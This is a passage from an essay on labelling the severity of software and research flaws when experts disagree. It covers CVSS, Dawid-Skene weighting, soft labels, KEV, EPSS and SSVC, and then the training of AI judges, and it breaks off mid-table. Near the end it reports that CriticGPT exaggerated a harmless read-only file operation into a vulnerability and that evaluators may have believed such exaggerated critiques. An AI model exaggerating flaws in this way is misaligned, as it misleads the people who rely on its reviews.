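The lower figure may not be the right one. If one reviewer in three spots a dangerous drug combination that the others overlooked, a majority vote discards the correct answer. The reviewers may also all have been too lenient with other doctors. A critic in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001), thought it reasonable to assume that many of them unconsciously wanted to show that things were not so bad. The critic also noted that the reviewers' figure of 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier study, whose reviewers had no such motive. Combining more reviews would reduce the scatter between doctors but would not correct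 any leniency they shared.

In *Patient safety alert*, Hayward said that the study generally supported the view that there was a big problem with medical errors, and he warned against oversimplifying it.

### Discussing until everyone agrees

A discussion can give raters new information, which a vote or an average cannot. In the drug trial example, Ben missed the flaw that Ann found, and she only has to show it to him. Someone can also point out that an attacker would need a password, or that the file is never used. This is a considerable advantage because much of the disagreement over severity seems to come from missed or misunderstood facts.

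But a meeting takes up everyone's time at once, and people may give in because they are tired or because they are disagreeing with their manager. Each group may also settle on its own standard, as the recreated NIH panels did, so a consensus label may depend heavily on who spoke first or most confidently.

It helps if experts discuss the facts but keep their ratings private. They can each rate the flaw alone, exchange reasons, and then rate it alone again. If the second ratings converge, the organizer can look at the reasons to see whether an expert learned something or merely gave way. The first ratings are worth keeping because they are the only record of how far apart the experts were before the discussion.

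### Ranking flaws two at a time

Some experts find it easier to say which of two flaws is worse than to score either one. Comparing pairs also avoids the effects of differences in strictness and cut-offs, since a reviewer who calls everything critical must still choose. But the comparisons only rank the flaws, so even the worst one on the list could be trivial.

Mell and colleagues used comparisons like these to check the CVSS formula, and their report shows how much work goes into merging several rankings. The 12 experts were volunteers from the CVSS SIG who worked for organisations such as Cisco, Microsoft and Dell, and all of them co-authored the report. The researchers told them to judge by their own opinion, not the existing scores, though they presumably knew many of those scores from maintaining the system.

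A program showed each expert two combinations of CVSS answers at a time. The expert chose whether the first was much less severe than the second, less severe, equal, more severe or much more severe. The program placed each new combination by having the expert compare it with the middle of the sorted list, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Sorting 66 combinations this way takes at most 335 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 2,145. The experts took an average of three and a half hours, and the quickest took about 40 minutes.

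On average, two experts disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. They gave opposite answers for 14.4%, and for the other 8.1% one expert considered the pair equal and the other didn't. This is fairly good agreement, although one expert's ranking looked very different from everyone else's because the expert had sorted the whole list backwards. The researchers reversed it after checking with the expert.

Another expert disagreed with colleagues on 35.2% of the pairs, more than anyone else, and offered to redo the ranking. The second ranking was about as unusual as the first, so the expert may well have had unusual views. But the two rankings disagreed with each other on 27.9% of the pairs, which is more than two different experts typically did. Using the second ranking instead of the first hardly changed the final results.

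To merge the rankings, the researchers held a vote on each pair. They turned every two opposing votes into a single vote for "equal". If four experts said the first combination was worse, four said the second was, and two said they were equal, the pair ended up with six votes for "equal". The researchers reasoned that two combinations must be close if experts can't agree which is worse. That makes sense if the experts are all estimating the same thing with some error. But if four of them care most about secrecy and four care most about service, the merged ranking will contain a tie that eight of the ten experts reject.

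Majority votes on pairs can also contradict one another. If three experts rank three flaws from most to least serious as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three think A is worse than B, two think B is worse than C, and two think C is worse than A. The researchers accepted the most decisive votes first and dropped any later vote that completed such a circle, which removed 130 of the 2,145 votes. The merged ranking had 16 levels of severity.

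The experts had supplied an order but no scores. The researchers gave each level a score at or near the median official CVSS score of its members, adjusted slightly where necessary to fit the order. This produced the differences mentioned earlier, 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 combinations changed band, moving from 6.8 to 7.2. When the researchers left out one expert at a time, the largest difference averaged 0.52.

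The 0.13 therefore measures how far the official scores would have to move to match the experts' order. It doesn't measure whether a flaw with a score of 9.8 deserves 9.8. If CVSS halved every score, the order would stay the same and the average difference would shrink to roughly 0.07, so the formula would seem to fit even better. Mell and colleagues defend the scores mainly as a way to put vulnerabilities in order, and they say that nobody has formally checked the formula's accuracy on the other 2,430 combinations that do some damage.

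The measured differences shrank as more experts' rankings were merged, then mostly levelled off, as one would expect if merging cancels individual mistakes. Merging does not remove anything the SIG's members all believe, right or wrong. The comparison can show that the formula reflects its maintainers' opinion, but a group with different priorities might have produced a different order. *The Generation of Software Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (Mell, 2022) also used this approach to produce priorities for privacy and security controls.

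### Working out which raters to trust

Every method so far gives each rater the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without an answer key, and people who build datasets still use it widely. It assumes that every item has one true label, that each rater's chance of giving any particular label depends only on the item's true label, and that raters make mistakes independently of one another.

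The method works in four steps:

1. Guess how likely each label is for each item, for instance from the shares of the vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and work out how common each label is and how often each rater gives each answer when each label is true.
3. Use those rates to recalculate how likely each label is for each item. An answer from a rater who seems accurate now counts for more.
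4. Go back to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is "serious" is proportional to

(share of items that are serious) × (each rater's chance of giving the answer he or she gave, if the item is serious, all multiplied together)

The method does the same for "minor" and then scales the two results so that they add up to 1.

This method can work very well when raters differ in care or skill. It soon gives almost no weight to someone who answers at random. Even the expert who sorted everything backwards could be useful, because the method would treat that person's "minor" as evidence for "serious".

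Its effect on a minority with a considered view is less welcome. Suppose that five people who never make careless mistakes rate 100 confirmed flaws at the pharmacy. They all agree on 60 of the flaws, and half of those are serious. The other 40 are leaks of customer data, which three raters always call minor and two always call serious.

The method starts by giving each leak a 40% chance of being serious, because two of the five raters called it serious. Step 2 estimates that the three raters in the majority never call a minor flaw serious and that the other two, who are privacy-minded, do so 44% of the time. Step 3 therefore gives those two less weight, and the chance that a leak is serious falls to 15%. It falls to 1% after a second round and soon to practically zero. The method's final estimate is that the two privacy-minded raters wrongly call 57% of minor flaws serious.

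The method turns a 60–40 split into near certainty without any new evidence about leaks. That certainty comes only from assuming that one side must be wrong and that the larger side is more likely to be right. If one rater in the majority changed sides, the method would label every leak serious with the same near certainty.

This is reasonable if the two raters have misunderstood how the software stores data, but not if they understand it perfectly and care more about privacy. The ratings are identical in both cases, so someone would have to ask the raters for their reasons to tell which applies. The method also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If they all saw an AI model's rating before choosing their own, as may have happened with the firms that check Claude's findings, the method will treat the model's influence as independent agreement.

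### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can also record the spread of the ratings as a soft label instead of choosing one answer. For the stored cross-site scripting flaw, the soft label would be 1% none, 3% low, 45% medium, 38% high and 12% critical. Researchers who favour keeping these differences in the data often call this approach perspectivism. They argue that when informed people see an item differently, a single label discards real information, usually starting with the minority's view.

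Soft labels are useful for severity because a flaw that everyone rates medium is different from one that half the experts consider trivial and half consider a disaster, even if the average rating is the same. Whoever fixes the second flaw may want to find out why the experts are divided. In the pharmacy example, a soft label would at least show that a sizeable group considers leaks serious.

Experts' severity ratings can differ for more than one reason. *Problem Prioritization in Usability Evaluation* found that evaluators' ratings of a problem's impact and persistence were only weakly related to how many evaluators had reported the problem. It suggests that evaluators may represent different groups of users, or that their severity ratings may be unreliable. If they represent different groups, it would be worth keeping the ratings separate. If the ratings are unreliable, it would be better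 to average them. Asking the same people to rate some of the flaws again would help show which explanation applies.

Soft labels also need more raters than most projects can afford. If 40% of all qualified experts would call a flaw high, then in about a third of randomly chosen panels of ten, either fewer than three or more than five members would call it high. A soft label from only three raters gives very little information about what a larger group would think.

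Asking experts for a single answer can also make them appear to disagree when they don't. Two experts might both consider medium and high equally reasonable, but if one picks medium and the other picks high, a soft label records a disagreement. In a 2025 study of language models that act as judges, Luke Guerdan and colleagues proposed letting human raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Compared with this approach, the usual method of asking for a single answer sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse by their measure. The change would be easy to make for severity ratings, since an expert torn between two bands would only have to tick both.

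The main objection to soft labels is that a decision still needs one answer. The pharmacy must either release the update or hold it, and somebody has to choose which flaw to fix first.

The answer doesn't have to go into the data, though. Suppose an emergency repair costs €1,000, and leaving a critical flaw until the next regular update would cost €9,000 on average. The repair is worth it if the probability that the flaw is critical is above about 11% (1,000 / 9,000). If the soft label's 12% were that probability, the company should make the emergency repair, even though most raters didn't consider the flaw critical. The company couldn't have seen this from a single label of medium or high. Another company with different costs could reasonably decide to wait based on the same soft label.

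The share of raters who hold a view isn't always the probability that the view is correct. If 12% of raters think an attacker can reach the login page, 12% might be a fair estimate of the chance that one can, provided the raters are about as likely to be right as their numbers suggest. But if the raters agree about the facts and 12% of them care enormously about privacy, that 12% isn't the probability of anything. The company then has to decide how much weight to give those raters' concerns, which it can't do just by counting them.

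## Reference labels from rules, tests, outcomes and decisions

A reference label built from expert ratings can change when the experts on the panel change. To avoid this, a developer could check a rating against a rulebook, test what the flaw does, wait to see whether it causes harm, or work out which decision the flaw should lead to.

### Following a rulebook

With a rulebook, a rating is correct if it follows from the documentation. Wunder and colleagues chose the right answers for their CVSS survey this way. The judge checks a few narrow answers, such as whether the attacker needs an account, and a program calculates the score from them, so the judge doesn't need an opinion about how much the flaw matters. FIRST makes these checks possible by requiring anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the answers behind it.

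Raters can apply a rulebook very consistently. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents, one researcher rated the threats using a rubric, and eight other people then applied it too. After practising on two examples, they answered 11 questions from CVSS 4.0 and 10 others about each threat, and a formula converted their answers into severity bands. The bands matched the first researcher's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). Some of this agreement could be due to chance if most threats belonged in the same band. Even perfect agreement would show only that people apply the rubric the same way, not that a "critical" threat would do more damage than a "high" one.

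A rule can also measure the wrong thing. If a hospital's rule classifies typing errors as minor, a rater who gives that label to a misplaced decimal point in a dosage table is correct under the rule, even if the error could kill someone.

Critics of CVSS think many organisations have a similar problem. *Towards Improving CVSS*, by Jonathan Spring and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that too many organisations use base scores to decide how much risk a vulnerability poses to them, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. Art Manion, who had contributed to CVSS, made the point in his slides for a 2017 talk, *Desperately Seeking Severity*. He had been looking for information to help him make better decisions about risk, but had found numbers for a vulnerability's immediate severity and impact.

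Some organisations have little choice about using the scores this way. FIRST's *User Guide* for CVSS 3.1 mentions that merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scored 4.0 or higher.

A CVSS base score can miss the risk of physical injury. *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, includes a flaw that lets an attacker make certain Medtronic pumps deliver insulin. NVD scored it 5.3, which is medium. The attack works only if the user has turned on two options that are off by default, so part of the low score is reasonable. But the base questions in CVSS 3 cover secrecy, integrity and availability, not whether the attack could injure anyone. Even if a rater followed every rule to reach 5.3, a patient who wears the pump could reasonably call the flaw critical.

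Labels from a rulebook also depend on expert opinion, because experts wrote the rules. Mell and colleagues at NIST (2022) wrote that the CVSS formula has features that are "both unintuitive and unjustified by the CVSS specification", and they could check the formula only against its maintainers' opinions.

### Testing what the flaw does

Testing a flaw's consequences means trying to make them happen instead of arguing about whether they could. In security, the test is usually a proof of concept, which is code that exploits the flaw. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* describes researchers and vendors regularly exchanging such code to demonstrate a vulnerability and develop a patch.

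A weak judge can often verify that an attack works without understanding it. Suppose a critic claims anyone on the internet can read the online pharmacy's customer records. The judge sets up a copy of the site with invented customers and hides a random 20-character code in one of their records. She gives the critic only what a stranger would have, and asks for the code. If the critic returns it, the records are not safe. She can then install the proposed fix, hide a new code and ask again.

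The judge still has to check the starting conditions. Someone could demonstrate the Temporal Server flaw by starting with a privileged internal credential, but that would not show what an attacker without one could do. A successful demonstration shows that the flaw can do at least that much damage in one setup, but not how common the setup is or how bad the damage would be. Marta and Jonas could both watch the customer records leak and still disagree about whether to fix the leak or the outage first.

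A failed demonstration is harder to interpret. The tester may have lacked skill or time, used the wrong version of the software, or missed a second flaw that makes the first one dangerous. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 confirmed flaws are severe, and a tester who spends a week on each can demonstrate serious harm for 60% of the severe ones and none of the others. The tester succeeds with 18 flaws and fails with 82, of which 12 are severe. A failure lowers the chance that a flaw is severe from 30% to about 15%. That is useful evidence, but labelling all 82 flaws minor would mislabel 40% of the severe ones.

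A failed attempt to demonstrate harm gives the judge stronger evidence that a flaw is minor when the tester tried harder. If a skilled critic who is paid only for demonstrating harm fails after a month, the flaw is probably less dangerous than it looked. A vendor's failure to break its own product in an afternoon is much weaker evidence.

For a scientific paper, the equivalent test is to correct the error and rerun the analysis. The judge should first write down which conclusion she is testing, because an error can overturn one conclusion without affecting another. For example, correcting the arithmetic in the black plastic study overturns the claim that exposure is close to the EPA's reference dose, but not the claim that exposure is below that dose.

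This kind of test could help Ann and Dev, who disagreed about a drug trial that left out patients who had dropped out. If the researchers have those patients' blood pressure readings, they can include them and see whether the drug still appears to work. If not, they could assume that the drug did nothing for anyone who dropped out. If the drug still seems to help, Dev has a good case that the flaw is minor. If the benefit disappears, the result is less clear, because the assumption may be too pessimistic.

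An error may be harmful even if correcting it leaves the conclusion unchanged. A second error may be hiding its effect, or other researchers may copy the wrong formula into work where it matters more. Some flaws also can't be tested by correcting them and recalculating. For example, no calculation can supply a comparison group that a trial lacked.

### Waiting to see whether attackers use it

Another possible standard for a software vulnerability is what attackers later do with it. Since November 2021, CISA has kept a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, or KEV. Before adding a vulnerability, CISA requires a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear action users can take, such as installing an update. Scanning for the flaw or publishing a proof of concept doesn't count as exploitation.

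A listing doesn't show that anyone suffered harm. CISA counts failed attempts, including attacks on systems that turn out not to be vulnerable and on honeypots (decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers). The criteria don't include how much damage the attackers did. Outsiders also can't always check the evidence. SecurityWeek reported that some listed flaws had no public reports of exploitation, though CISA had confirmed to it that attackers had used all of them.

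A flaw's absence from a list of exploited vulnerabilities is even weaker evidence that it is harmless. A thief who copies a database quietly may leave nothing for anyone to report. The lists also differ in size. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* had 1,380 entries at one count, while the security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list with 4,599, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) mentions evidence of attackers exploiting around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month. Whether a judge's prediction that attackers will use a flaw counts as correct could therefore depend on the list used to score it.

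Listings can also come late. CISA listed CVE-2022-2586 in June 2024, nearly two years after the flaw was published, according to the software company Minimus. The listing date doesn't show when exploitation began, so attackers may have been using the flaw long before then.

#### Forecasting exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives an answer sooner, but the answer is a forecast. FIRST publishes a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit each CVE in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model uses information such as the vulnerability's age, its vendor, online mentions, public exploit code and CVSS answers. FIRST doesn't share the model or its underlying data.

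EPSS has drawbacks as a reference label. A judge trained to match it would learn to imitate another model, including that model's mistakes. EPSS also uses CVSS answers as inputs, so it is not a fully independent check on CVSS ratings. And it estimates only how likely exploitation is, while severity as expected loss also depends on how much damage attackers would do.

EPSS forecasts seem to be improving. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes a new version, released in June 2026, that covers more than 318,000 CVEs. By the developers' own figures, it scored 0.633 on a measure of how well the model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above others, up from 0.514 for the old version. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gets about 0.025. An update like this can also change a label copied from EPSS, even if nothing about the flaw has changed.

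In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) compared EPSS with CVSS by reconstructing the scores each vulnerability had 30 days after publication. They selected the top 5% by each system, then counted how many of those vulnerabilities CISA listed in the next 180 days.

| | Published 17 March–31 December 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
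| Later listed by CISA | 40 | 11 |
| Of those, in the EPSS top 5% | 16 | 3 |
| Of those, in the CVSS top 5% | 5 | 4 |
| Possible CVSS results with other tie-breaks | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |

So many vulnerabilities scored 9.8 on CVSS that a tie-breaking rule filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places in the 2025 selection. EPSS still outperforms CVSS in 2025 no matter how the ties are broken. For early 2026, the two systems are too close to separate. There were only 11 listings, and one more or fewer would change the comparison.

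Ordinary accuracy is useless for events this rare, because a judge who always predicted no listing by CISA would have been right about 99.9% of the time. Many of the listings also came too early to test a rating made on day 30. CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 vulnerabilities by then, more than twice as many as it added in the following 180 days.

The result for a flaw can also depend on the day of the comparison. A week after its publication, CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%, which put it in the top 5% under both systems. By day 30, the researchers' rules had replaced the 9.9 with NVD's score of 8.8, which dropped the flaw from the CVSS selection, while its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. CISA listed it in March 2026, so it counts as a success for CVSS on day 7 but not on day 30. *ThreatLens* (2026) warns about the related mistake of evaluating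 a model using information that wasn't available when it made its prediction.

#### One outcome can't show that a forecast was wrong

Koscinski and colleagues are more critical of EPSS. They found that fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list had an EPSS probability above 50% at any point before CISA listed them, and concluded that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation.

Checking whether exploited flaws had forecasts above 50% is a poor test of a probability forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 flaws a 10% chance of exploitation, and attackers exploit 100 of them. The forecasts match the overall exploitation rate exactly, though none of them was above 50%. A better test groups flaws with similar forecasts and compares each group's average forecast with the share that attackers exploited. The forecaster's ability to tell flaws apart also matters, since giving every flaw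 the average probability isn't much help to someone choosing what to repair.

Outcomes are therefore better for scoring a judge over hundreds of flaws than for labelling a single flaw. If a flaw had a 30% chance of being exploited and attackers never use it, neither the people who expected a 30% chance nor those who rushed to fix it were wrong.

### When the rating changes the outcome

People act on severity ratings, and this can make good ratings look bad. Suppose a company has 100 dangerous flaws and 100 mild ones, and a rater labels them all correctly. If the company didn't hurry to repair any of them, attackers would exploit 30 of the dangerous flaws and five of the mild ones. But the company repairs the dangerous flaws within days, so attackers exploit only three. It leaves the mild ones for later, and attackers still exploit five. Anyone who compared the labels with these outcomes would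 conclude that the flaws labelled mild were slightly more dangerous.

Forecasts have the same problem. Empirical Security writes that teams use EPSS to make decisions about repairs. Each time such a team prevents an attack that EPSS rated as likely, the forecast looks a little less accurate.

Official lists also prompt repairs. CISA (2026) issued a directive in June that ties US federal agencies' repair deadlines partly to whether a flaw is in the KEV catalogue. Under the deadlines in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, an agency has 60 days to fix a flaw that is on a publicly exposed system, gives an attacker only partial control and is hard to exploit automatically, but 14 days if the flaw is in the catalogue. Listing a flaw after an attack may well prevent later attacks, in which case the total damage will understate how dangerous the flaw was.

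A critical rating might also make exploitation more likely by drawing attackers' attention, or easier to notice, since defenders may watch more closely for attacks on famous flaws. CISA acknowledges that publishing a proof of concept can increase the chance of an attack, so a demonstration meant to establish severity may also change the outcome. It is hard to tell how large these effects are. Martinuz and Ceravolo, for example, didn't track repairs, so we can't tell from their results how many listings a high score prevented.

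Counting attempted attacks avoids part of the problem, because an attack on a repaired system or a honeypot is still evidence that someone wanted to use the flaw. But attackers may stop trying once most systems have the fix. A company could also record when it repaired each system and count only the attacks before that date, though systems that wait longest for repairs may differ in other ways. Randomising the order of repairs would be the cleanest test, but a company could do this responsibly only for flaws that can safely wait until the next scheduled update.

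### The right decision for a particular organisation

A company deciding whether to repair a flaw tonight or next month may not need a severity score. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, proposed the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree to recommend an action. They called their trees an "informed hypothesis" and invited others to test them.

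CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives an example tree for organisations that install other people's software. It has four possible results:

- "Defer" means doing nothing for now.
- "Scheduled" means waiting for regular maintenance.
- "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary.
- "Immediate" means putting everyone on the repair, even if the organisation has to pause its normal work.

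Suppose that attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a web server program and can automate the attack. The online pharmacy uses the program for its public website, and an attacker could stop it from doing business altogether. A museum uses the same program on an isolated computer that shows slides in the lobby. The two organisations would answer the tree's questions like this:

| Question | Pharmacy | Museum |
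|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | Active | Active |
| How exposed is the system? | Open | Small |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | Yes | Yes |
| How badly could it affect people or the organisation's mission? | Very high | Low |
| Recommended action | Immediate | Scheduled |

Both recommendations are correct under the tree. A judge with a single reference label for the flaw would have to mark one of the organisations wrong.

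The right action also changes with the facts. If nobody had exploited the flaw or published a way to exploit it, the result would be "out-of-cycle" for the pharmacy and "defer" for the museum. If attackers were exploiting it but the pharmacy effectively restricted access, its result would also be "out-of-cycle". A reference label for a decision therefore needs a date and a description of the organisation.

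One advantage of using decisions as the standard is that some disagreements don't change the result. The tree has 72 combinations of answers, and 42 of them lead to "scheduled". If attackers could automate the use of a flaw but haven't exploited it, nobody has demonstrated it publicly, and access to the system is restricted, the result is "scheduled" whether the harm would be low or very high. Marta and Jonas could then disagree completely about the harm and still agree on what to do. But if attackers are already exploiting the same kind of flaw on an open system, the choice between medium and high harm determines whether the pharmacy has to stop its normal work.

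#### How far SSVC users agree

CERT/CC measured agreement in a pilot test before it published the first version of SSVC. Six analysts used the same information sheets to assess nine vulnerabilities. They recorded their answers independently, then met to discuss differences and could change their answers. The agreement figures are Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| What the analysts assessed | Fleiss' kappa |
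|---|---|
| Whether anyone was exploiting the flaw | 0.807 |
| How much control an attacker would gain | 0.679 |
| How exposed the system was | 0.480 |
| Effect on the organisation's mission | 0.146 |
| Effect on safety | 0.122 |
| Final priority for an organisation using the software | 0.295 |
| Final priority for the software's supplier | 0.226 |

The analysts agreed well about whether attackers were using a flaw, but hardly better than chance about how much harm it could do. CERT/CC found that the analysts had the same information but made widely varying background assumptions about safety and mission. The low figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because the questions about harm had five options and Fleiss' kappa ignores how far apart two answers are on the scale. No two analysts were more than two steps apart on the five-step safety scale. On the final priority for users, however,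 they were sometimes two steps apart out of a possible three, as far apart as "scheduled" and "immediate".

Five of the six analysts had also designed SSVC, so outsiders would probably have agreed with each other less. CERT/CC made about ten changes to SSVC after the pilot but didn't repeat the experiment, so the pilot can't show how consistently people use SSVC today.

The same question may be the easiest for AI models. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested language models on SSVC's questions. Google's Gemini reached an F1 score of 0.79 on whether anyone was exploiting a flaw. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. A weak judge can look up reports of attacks, but those reports don't show what an outage would do to a particular hospital.

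CISA's table of deadlines for federal agencies depends only on whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack and whether they would gain total control. It leaves out the questions about harm to people and missions, so the answers should be easier to check. But two agencies that give the same four answers get the same deadline, even if one uses the software to publish a canteen menu and the other to dispatch ambulances.

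#### What makes a decision right

An SSVC tree is another kind of rulebook, because people decided which combinations of inputs call for which action. CERT/CC's *Tree Customization* describes the developers' goal as producing a tree that people can use without unnecessary effort, rather than fitting one to data. A judge can check whether an organisation followed its tree, but this won't show whether the tree was good.

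An alternative is to call a decision right if it had the lowest expected cost given what people knew at the time. In the earlier example of a €1,000 emergency repair and a €9,000 loss from waiting, the repair was worth it if the chance that the flaw was critical exceeded about 11%. If one expert puts that chance at 20% and another at 60%, both should recommend the repair. The repair was the right decision even if the flaw turns out to be harmless.

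This standard also allows a judge's mistakes to be scored by their expected cost, so that near misses are penalised less. If the chance is 12%, waiting has an expected cost of €1,080, which is only €80 more than the repair. If the chance is 60%, waiting is expected to cost €4,400 more than the repair, so a judge who recommends it would be penalised much more. But someone has to supply the probabilities and costs, and experts can disagree about both.

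One flaw can get very different labels under these standards without anyone making a mistake. CERT/CC's pilot included a flaw in the finance program Sage XRT Treasury that could give any logged-in user full access to powerful database functions. NVD scored it 8.8, close to critical. The analysts' most common answers, including that there was no evidence of exploitation, led to a recommendation to repair it at the next scheduled maintenance.

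| Standard | What it measures | When it is available | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | Whether the rating follows the documentation | Once someone has described the flaw well enough to answer the rulebook's questions | Anyone who knows the rules and the relevant facts |
| Test of consequences | What the flaw does in one setup, or whether correcting it changes a stated conclusion | Once someone has built the demonstration or rerun the analysis | Anyone who can see the result and judge whether the starting conditions were realistic |
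| Later outcomes | Whether anyone detected an attack or other harm | Sometimes within days, often after months or years, and sometimes never | People with access to the evidence of harm, which may be private |
| Right decision | Whether an action suits a particular organisation, given what it knew | Once the organisation knows its exposure and possible losses, until the facts change | Someone who knows the organisation and accepts its decision rule or its estimates of cost |

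## Training and scoring a weak judge when severity is disputed

Suppose a developer uses expert ratings as the reference label, and 60% of qualified experts would rate a flaw high while 40% would rate it medium. A judge that always answers "high" will match a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen experts will match each other only 52% of the time, since both say "high" in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and both say "medium" in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The judge therefore agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other, even though it could give its answer without reading about the flaw.

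Real ratings have the same problem. For the stored cross-site scripting flaw in the CVSS survey, a judge that always answered "medium" would have matched 45% of the participants, while pairs of participants agreed 36% of the time. Using the majority's rating as the label widens the gap. On a set of flaws that all split the experts 60/40, a judge that always gave the majority's rating would score 100%, and the average expert would score 60%.

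### What different scores reward

Counting matches rewards a judge for naming the most popular label. With the Brier score, the judge instead gives each label a probability. The score is calculated by squaring the difference between each probability and the result, which is 1 if the expert chose that label and 0 if not, then adding up the squares. With two labels, a perfect forecast gets the best score, 0, and a completely confident mistake gets the worst, 2.

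A judge that forecasts 60% high and 40% medium loses 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 if the expert says "high", and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 if the expert says "medium". Its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72, or 0.48.

| What the judge reports | Chance of matching a random expert | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| "High", with certainty | 60% | 0.80 |
| The rating of one random expert, with certainty | 52% | 0.96 |
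| 50% high, 50% medium | No single answer | 0.50 |
| 60% high, 40% medium | No single answer | 0.48 |

A judge minimizes its expected loss under the Brier score by reporting the proportion of experts who choose each severity rating, so training on that score rewards it for learning which flaws experts disagree about. If it instead earns a point for each match with an expert's rating, it learns to give the most common rating even when the experts are almost evenly split.

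The Brier score still doesn't show how much of a judge's loss comes from expert disagreement and how much from the judge's inability to tell flaws apart. For example, experts might split 60/40 between high and medium on every flaw in one set, but agree on every flaw in another, rating 60% of them high and 40% medium. A judge that forecasts 60/40 for every flaw has an average loss of 0.48 on both sets. No judge could do better on the first set, but a judge that could tell the high flaws from the medium ones could reduce its loss to zero on the second. Developers should therefore publish the judge's loss beside the lowest loss that the experts' disagreement allows, which they can estimate only if several experts rate each flaw.

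Even the best possible score shows only that the judge can predict what experts will say. If most of them overlook that an attacker needs a password, the judge will score best by predicting their mistaken severity rating.

### Critics that learned from helpfulness ratings

OpenAI's early work on critics collected severity labels but made little use of them in training. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, contractors criticised summaries and marked each criticism minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. The model learned to imitate the criticisms and to predict whether a person would call a criticism valid and helpful, which was a yes-or-no label. The researchers didn't train a model to predict severity.

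In one of the paper's randomly chosen samples, a summary contained "principals" where it needed "principles", and all five of the model's criticisms were about that word. The highest-scoring one got 0.73 out of 1 for helpfulness. In another sample, the model pointed out that a summary had wrongly described a Navy ship as moving people away from coronavirus hotspots, and this criticism got 0.78. The score estimates whether a criticism is helpful, not how much it matters, so criticism of a spelling mistake can score nearly as high as criticism of a factual error.

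The researchers also tried using severity to choose between answers. The model wrote several answers and a criticism of each, people rated the criticisms, and the answer with the least damaging criticism won. Choosing from four answers worked better than choosing from two. Choosing from eight was possibly worse than choosing from four, though the results were noisy. An answer can win because the critic missed its worst flaw, and having more answers gives more chances for that to happen.

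CriticGPT, the model in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, came two years later. Contractors rated its critiques of computer code from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether a critique missed a severe problem, raised a nitpick or invented a bug. But the reward model used to train it learned only from the contractors' overall rankings, so a nitpick lowered the critic's reward only if it affected how contractors ranked the critique overall.

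The contractors agreed more often about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about nitpicks or missed severe problems. OpenAI used this by having contractors plant bugs in the code, so that whoever compared the critiques knew at least one bug to look for. Planting a bug gives a reliable label for its existence but not for its severity.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for code in which people had previously found a bug. The researchers acknowledge that CriticGPT sometimes exaggerates. In one sample, it correctly found that a program could let users open files outside a permitted folder, but it also warned that opening a file in read-only mode "could create unintended vulnerabilities", even though read-only mode is the more cautious option.

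OpenAI also had CriticGPT examine answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Contractors then used its critiques to review answers in which it had reported a problem, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. Checking whether a flaw lowers the rating is a sensible way to screen out trivial ones, but a critic can also lower a rating by exaggerating. In some of the 24%, contractors may have believed an exaggerated critique.

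Newer studies, such as Kim and colleagues' and *PROBE*, ask separately whether a flaw is real and how much it matters.

### Severity marks in translation

Researchers in machine translation include severity in the score. Under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in a translation as minor or major. In a 2021 study, Markus Freitag and his colleagues at Google counted most minor errors as one point and most major errors as five. They then compared automatic judges with the professionals' totals and found that some of these judges could do better than crowd workers.

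The weights can determine which translation counts as worse. Suppose Translation A has one major error and Translation B has four minor ones. If a major error counts as five minor ones, A is worse, but if it counts as three, B is worse. On the scale that OpenAI gave its contractors, a major flaw is about four times as severe as a minor one, so the two translations would roughly tie. Even if every translator agrees on every mark, whether an automatic judge is right to prefer A can depend on the weights.

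### Predicting CVSS scores

Public databases contain CVSS answers for many thousands of vulnerabilities, so they are an obvious source of labels for a severity judge. Three recent studies used labels from different sources:

| Study | Who supplied the labels | Best result | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
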